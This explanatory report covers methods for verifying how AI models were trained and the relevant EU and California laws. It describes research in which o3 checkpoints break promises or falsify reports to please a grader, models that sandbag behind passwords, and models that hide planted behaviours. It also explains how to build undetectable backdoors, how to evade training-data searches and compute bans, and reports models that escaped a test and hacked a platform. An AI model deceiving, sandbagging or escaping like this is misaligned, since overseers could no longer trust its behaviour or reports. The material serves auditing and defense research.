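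1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each followed the grader's supposed preference.

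The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may conclude that users like it too.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. Most tests concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each checkpoint, they made 36 fine-tuned versions, covering three style choices, both directions, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests and weak or mixed on others.

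Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
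|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave a similar pattern.

To validate the method, the researchers trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party, and the method identified that party in nearly every comparison. The exception was a version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Later checkpoints of o3 might have absorbed the documents better, which would widen the gap without any change in goals. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and judged none sufficient. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

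The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. Even if a developer proved which grader it ran and an inspector confirmed that this grader rewards honesty, the model could still break promises once it came to believe the grading had changed.

Verified records can help with such tests by giving auditors authentic checkpoints. The auditor also needs permission to fine-tune the model, and the results apply only to the kinds of task tested. The 36 fine-tuned versions took about 20 million tokens each, or about 720 million in total, which is under 0.005% of the tokens in Meta's pre-training run.

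### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a behaviour that no tester with realistic computing power will notice. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as an honestly trained one.

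How strong the result is depends on the type of model and on what the tester can see:

| Models covered | What the tester can see | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the model's answers to queries | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Random-feature networks with one hidden layer of cosine units | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
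| Random-feature networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common simple type | All the weights and the training data | Finding a small, densely connected group hidden in a random network is hard |

The construction for any classifier uses digital signatures. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures. A tester who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but could not find an input that triggers the change.

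In the random-feature networks, the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output layer. For the cosine version, the dishonest trainer draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret.

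The results for a tester with full access do not cover deep networks in which every layer changes during training, so they exclude ordinary language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extension to a class of neural networks and language models. The extension relies on obfuscation, a demanding technique for hiding how a program works. The paper also studies a statistical form of undetectability for a tester who can see the weights.

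In the random-feature constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. A replay or proof of training that uses those numbers without checking them will therefore not detect the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The seed that Choi and colleagues compute from a hash of the training data should serve the same purpose.

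If a verifier confirms the random numbers and every update, the main place left to hide a backdoor is the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples cannot be as hard to reconstruct as a cryptographic key. If a training procedure can teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker could not install rules that were too hard for the defender to learn.

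This is of limited help to an auditor, because the defender needs full access to the model and a supply of known triggers, which an auditor with no particular suspicion does not have. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training texts themselves to the secret rule.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

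*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Corrupting the answer for one particular pair x and y would gain an attacker nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair as input.

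Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the same approach works for a model if the true relationship it predicts is close to a linear or polynomial function. The user can then clean one prediction at a time. If the true relationship is close to a function with a few large Fourier weights, such as a shallow decision tree, the user can also produce an entire clean model. The user only has to query the model and makes no assumption about how its trainer behaved.

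The method makes a strong assumption about the true relationship. It does not work for chatbots, because nobody knows a simple formula for the right answer to an arbitrary request. Ordinary further training is not a reliable substitute, because the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

These theorems describe the most capable possible adversary. To find out how auditors do against weaker concealment, researchers train models with hidden behaviour and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can spot models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Marks and colleagues had already run a blind game, but without harmless decoys.

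One team, the red team, prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people, the blue team, had to say which were which:

| Stage | What the blue team could do | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
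| First | Read transcripts, try prompts, examine the model's internal signals | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second | Also train the models on up to 16 correct examples | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the blue team wrongly flagged all three harmless models as deceptive and missed one of the deceptive ones. Internal signals correctly pointed to deception in one model, but the harmless models' habits also triggered them. Training was the most useful tool, since a single correct example restored the full performance of both deceptive models, although it sometimes improved harmless ones too. An auditor may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without determining whether it was hiding anything.

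In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many texts for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal signals helped less.

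Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

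The human auditors did not know how the models had been trained, and the AI agent's tools did not include the training data. A verified training record would supply that information. Each behaviour in the second group of models was planted using 6,000 conversations, and the assistant displays the behaviour in half of them. Five of these conversations picked at random have a 97% chance of including an example. A real developer could hide a few thousand such conversations among billions of other documents, but the auditor could still search for suspicious ones.

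### Data that arrives indirectly

A search of the training data can also miss material that the developer used only indirectly. A developer could have one model paraphrase a pirated textbook and train a second model on the paraphrase, or train the first model on the book and the second on the first one's answers. Either way, the second model's training record would be accurate, but no passage from the book would appear in it.

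Even light editing can hide copied text from an exact search like the one in Liu and Sharma's log. If a match has to be at least 20 tokens long, changing every twentieth token leaves no unchanged run longer than 19. A much shorter minimum would flag many common phrases. The auditor could instead look for passages with a similar meaning, but many books explain the same facts, so similarity is weak evidence of copying.

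*AuditBench* shows how easily behaviour passes from one model to another. Sheshadri and colleagues created example conversations by having a version of Claude play a character with a hidden behaviour. The Llama models trained on these conversations all showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This does not measure how much of a book's content would pass between models in the same way.

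Reinforcement learning makes indirect use harder to trace. Membership inference usually tests a fixed text, but here the model writes its own answers during training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* therefore looks for changes in how a model responds to a question rather than memory of a particular answer. The grader can also pass on information. If a developer trained a reward model on forbidden material, it may give higher scores to answers that agree with that material, even though none of the text reaches the model being trained. The precision of the scores limits how much information they can carry. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so a million of them carry at most 125 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words of plain text.

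A developer that says it did not use certain books should state whether that claim also covers text and scores from models trained on those books. To check the broader claim, an auditor would need a training record for every model that wrote or scored any of the data. If another company's model wrote the text, the developer has no such record.

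## What auditors and regulators can check

Nearly every check on how a developer trained a model needs something that only the developer has, such as checkpoints, data or grader code. Whether a regulator can get it depends on the law. Most current laws require developers to describe their models but rely on them to do so accurately.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. The European Commission defines these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10²⁵ operations, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of such models have to notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them, according to the Commission's guidance. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many operations.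 Developers count the operations themselves. The Act also requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, for which the Commission has published a template.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

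The EU therefore starts from a statement but can ask for evidence. But the Act does not require developers to keep replayable checkpoints or train deterministically, so what is needed to replay the training may no longer exist when the AI Office asks for it. The office is also small for the job, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited.

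California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 leaves out. Before releasing a covered model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute or what data they used.

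SB 53 requires no outside audit. A large developer only has to disclose how much it involved third-party evaluators. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

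Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 2026, has no compute threshold. It requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the twelve items the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal data. An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, according to the law firm ECJ. A developer can truthfully answer that its data includes copyrighted works, as almost any large collection of web text does, without revealing whether it includes a particular book. The law also provides no compliance mechanism, as Crowell & Moring note in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

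Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from conducting covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

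Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could complete one without replaying any training steps. Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The Illinois law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.

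| Law | What the developer has to provide | Statement or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice above 10²⁵ operations, risk assessment, summary of training content | Statement, but the AI Office can demand documents and model access |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, risk summaries | Statement |
| California AB 2013 | Twelve-item summary of training data | Statement |
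| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, unless it chooses to hire an auditor | Evidence about internal controls, if there is an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency report, annual independent audit | Statement, plus whatever evidence the auditor examines |

### What a 1% replay would cost

A regulator that wanted evidence about training could start with a replay of randomly chosen steps. For a run at the EU threshold, on chips that reach the speed Meta reported:

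10²⁵ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5×10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

Replaying 1% of the training run takes about 70,000 chip-hours. At the $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used, this costs $130,000–150,000, compared with $13–15 million for the whole run. The replay would take 29 days on a hundred chips, or about four hours on a cluster the size of Meta's.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

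- The auditor's chips run as fast as the developer's. A small cluster may be slower because it has to divide the model differently.
- The developer can supply the weights and optimizer state at the start of every sampled step. If it saves them only every 1,000 steps, each interval will contain about ten sampled steps, and the auditor has to replay everything up to the last one. That means repeating about 90% of the run. Sampling whole intervals avoids this but gives fewer independent chances of detection.
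- Training was deterministic, and the auditor has the same type of chip and the same software. The slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre's group measured would cost the developer $0.2–1.3 million on a run of this price, which is more than the replay itself.
- Staff, storage and data transfer cost extra.

Few audit costs have been published. One comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated two OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A 1% replay would cost a little over a third of that. The comparison is rough because METR was investigating what models did after training, and the $400,000 covers only computing.

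Lack of compute is unlikely to stop a regulator from replaying 1% of a training run. But like any spot check, the replay would miss most lies that affect only a small part of the run.

### Runs that nobody declares

A transcript covers only the run it describes. A developer could declare a run of 9×10²⁴ operations, pass every replay, and train a larger model on other machines. If it sold the larger model, a customer could challenge the developer to prove that replies came from the declared weights. If it kept the model for internal use, outsiders would have nothing to compare with the transcript. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

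Ordinary bookkeeping is too coarse to reveal an undeclared training run. An owner of 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations uses 0.8% of them, which the owner could easily attribute to idle time, repairs or failed experiments.

Shavit designed the chip inspections described earlier to catch such runs. The firmware logs its hashes in a form the owner cannot alter, and inspectors check each selected chip for tampering before they read its log. For every logged hash, the owner must produce the matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them. The inspectors then replay parts of that transcript to check that the training followed the rules.

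A hidden training run leaves hashes that don't match any declared transcript. The owner can invent a transcript to match them, but it must pass the same tests as any other.

Shavit estimates 770 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips, or about 64 a month. For 64 inspections to have a 90% chance of finding a run of 10²⁵ operations, each needs a 3.5% chance, since 1 − 0.965⁶⁴ ≈ 0.9. With half as many inspections, the chance of finding the run would be 68% after one month and 90% after two, provided the run was still going. For a run the size of GPT-3, the chance per inspection falls to about 0.11%.

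The size of the fleet matters just as much. If the same run of 10²⁵ operations were hidden among a million chips, each inspection would have about a 0.35% chance of finding it, and inspectors would need to carry out about 650 a month. A regulator can catch very large runs with few inspections, but would need a dedicated inspection body to catch small runs across a whole country.

The inspectors also need a complete list of chips, because they can't sample a chip that isn't on it. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. Chips already in use without the logging feature would need new firmware or another form of monitoring.

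Employees may be the cheapest source of information about a hidden run, since a large one is hard to carry out without many of them knowing. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the cluster running may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Gao Ya (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Gao also reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

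### Agreements between states

A national regulator can fine a company or send in inspectors. Two rival governments would have to agree on inspections in advance, and each would suspect the other of using them to spy.

Earlier treaties have handled verification with mixed success. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards, which combine accounts of nuclear material with on-site inspections and, since 1997, environmental sampling. Inspectors routinely visit sites declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also lets one member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member has done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system.

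The nuclear comparison supports Shavit's emphasis on counting chips, since declared amounts of nuclear material have to balance. The chemical weapons comparison is less encouraging, because inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, and states may be reluctant to demand inspection of a suspected site when doing so amounts to a public accusation.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached from outside, and three that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attacks.

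Features built into chips are a particular problem for agreements between states, because a handful of companies design the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre's group argues that no international agreement can depend on trusting one firm's supply chain. An open chip design would avoid this problem, but governments would first have to agree on one. This is one reason the group prefers its own design, described earlier.

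Some proposals would verify a simpler rule that pauses large training runs but lets states keep using existing models. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that a data centre was not training. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and limit how much data each rack can exchange over the network that remains. Training depends on the fast network far more than answering users does. At one byte per weight, the gradient of a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, and sending it at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours.

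Someone cheating could compress the updates and send them less often. Suppose each rack trains by itself for 30 steps of ten seconds and then sends a compressed update of 27 gigabytes. Computing takes five minutes and sending takes 45 minutes, so training takes about ten times as long as normal. Training is still possible, though, and better compression would reduce the delay. Plan A therefore also includes replaying a sample of each rack's traffic and periodically wiping its memory, so that it cannot build up a long history of training.

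### Who sees the weights, and who runs the replay

A replay of 1% of the training steps exposes about 1% of the training data but all of the weights, as well as the training code and settings. The AI Office can demand access to models, whereas SB 813 leaves the terms of access to the developer and the auditor it hires.

The developer's own cluster would be the most convenient place to run the replay, because it has the right chips in the right layout and its secrets would stay on site. But the expected results are already in the transcript, so the developer's machines could return them without doing the calculation. Trusted hardware would make this harder, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

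If the auditor uses its own machines, it can be sure that the calculation took place, but the developer has to hand over its most valuable files. One compromise is to put the auditor's machines in a sealed room and limit how fast data can leave. This protects the model's weights well but does little for trade secrets that fit on a page. At one kilobit per second, leaking the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take 205 years, while leaking a page of training settings, about two kilobytes, would take 16 seconds.

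In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. The company could redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) collects objections from people who study or audit AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 of them, says auditors mainly need access to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also expects auditors who work in a company's offices to become too friendly with the people they audit, and the lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

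Auditors can also depend on developers for money. OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 in credits, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay its auditor at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. An auditor may still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. A regulator could avoid this by charging all large developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

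Expertise is harder to keep separate from AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and the companies can pay such people far more than a regulator can. People who write about AI regulation also move between companies and government. Of the contributors to a Carnegie report on California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives SB 53 reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

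Replays depend less on the auditor's judgement than most audits do. Another auditor with the same access can repeat the comparison, and the result does not depend on who asks for it, unlike the results of testing a finished model. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that frontier models answer slightly differently depending on the user's stated identity, and tend to be more cautious with users who say they work for AI companies.

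### The dispute over disclosure

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends the approach behind California's SB 53. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose their reasoning, and has public bodies check what they say. The report describes the law as a first step and recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

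SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It requires developers to report to the state, protects whistleblowers and penalizes false statements, but it gives the state no right to inspect a training run. One clause could lead to more verification. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. If coverage depends on a compute threshold, outsiders can't verify it without some record of the training.

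Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the disclosures omit the information that matters. For example, OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Orr doubts that longer lists would help much, because they would not show why the developer chose the data. The public does not know how the companies' web crawlers select pages, and this selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

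Replay and cryptographic proofs do not answer this objection, because they start from a dataset that the developer has already collected and filtered. Signed records of the earlier stages could show which filter the developer ran, but not why it chose that filter or what it rejected along the way. An auditor has to read internal documents and question the staff to learn that. Verification does help with Orr's narrower complaint about vagueness, since a commitment to the exact data gives an auditor a specific dataset to search when an author asks about a book.

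Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI has challenged AB 2013 on this ground and also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law while the case continues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. California replies that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", according to *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Law360).

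The trade-secret argument is stronger against publication than against a confidential audit. A public summary detailed enough to be useful also informs competitors, while a hash reveals nothing and an auditor can keep what it sees confidential. But the auditor sees far more than any summary would contain, so a leak could do more damage.

Industry is divided over the burden of compliance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because they would create state rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, partly because it based its standards on a model's size and took too little account of whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

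The cost of computing is a weaker objection for large developers. At the EU threshold, deterministic training and a 1% replay would together add roughly 3–9% to the cost of a training run, with the replay accounting for one percentage point. The objection is stronger for developers whose chip layouts make determinism more expensive, and for those that would have to rebuild their training software to produce a usable record.
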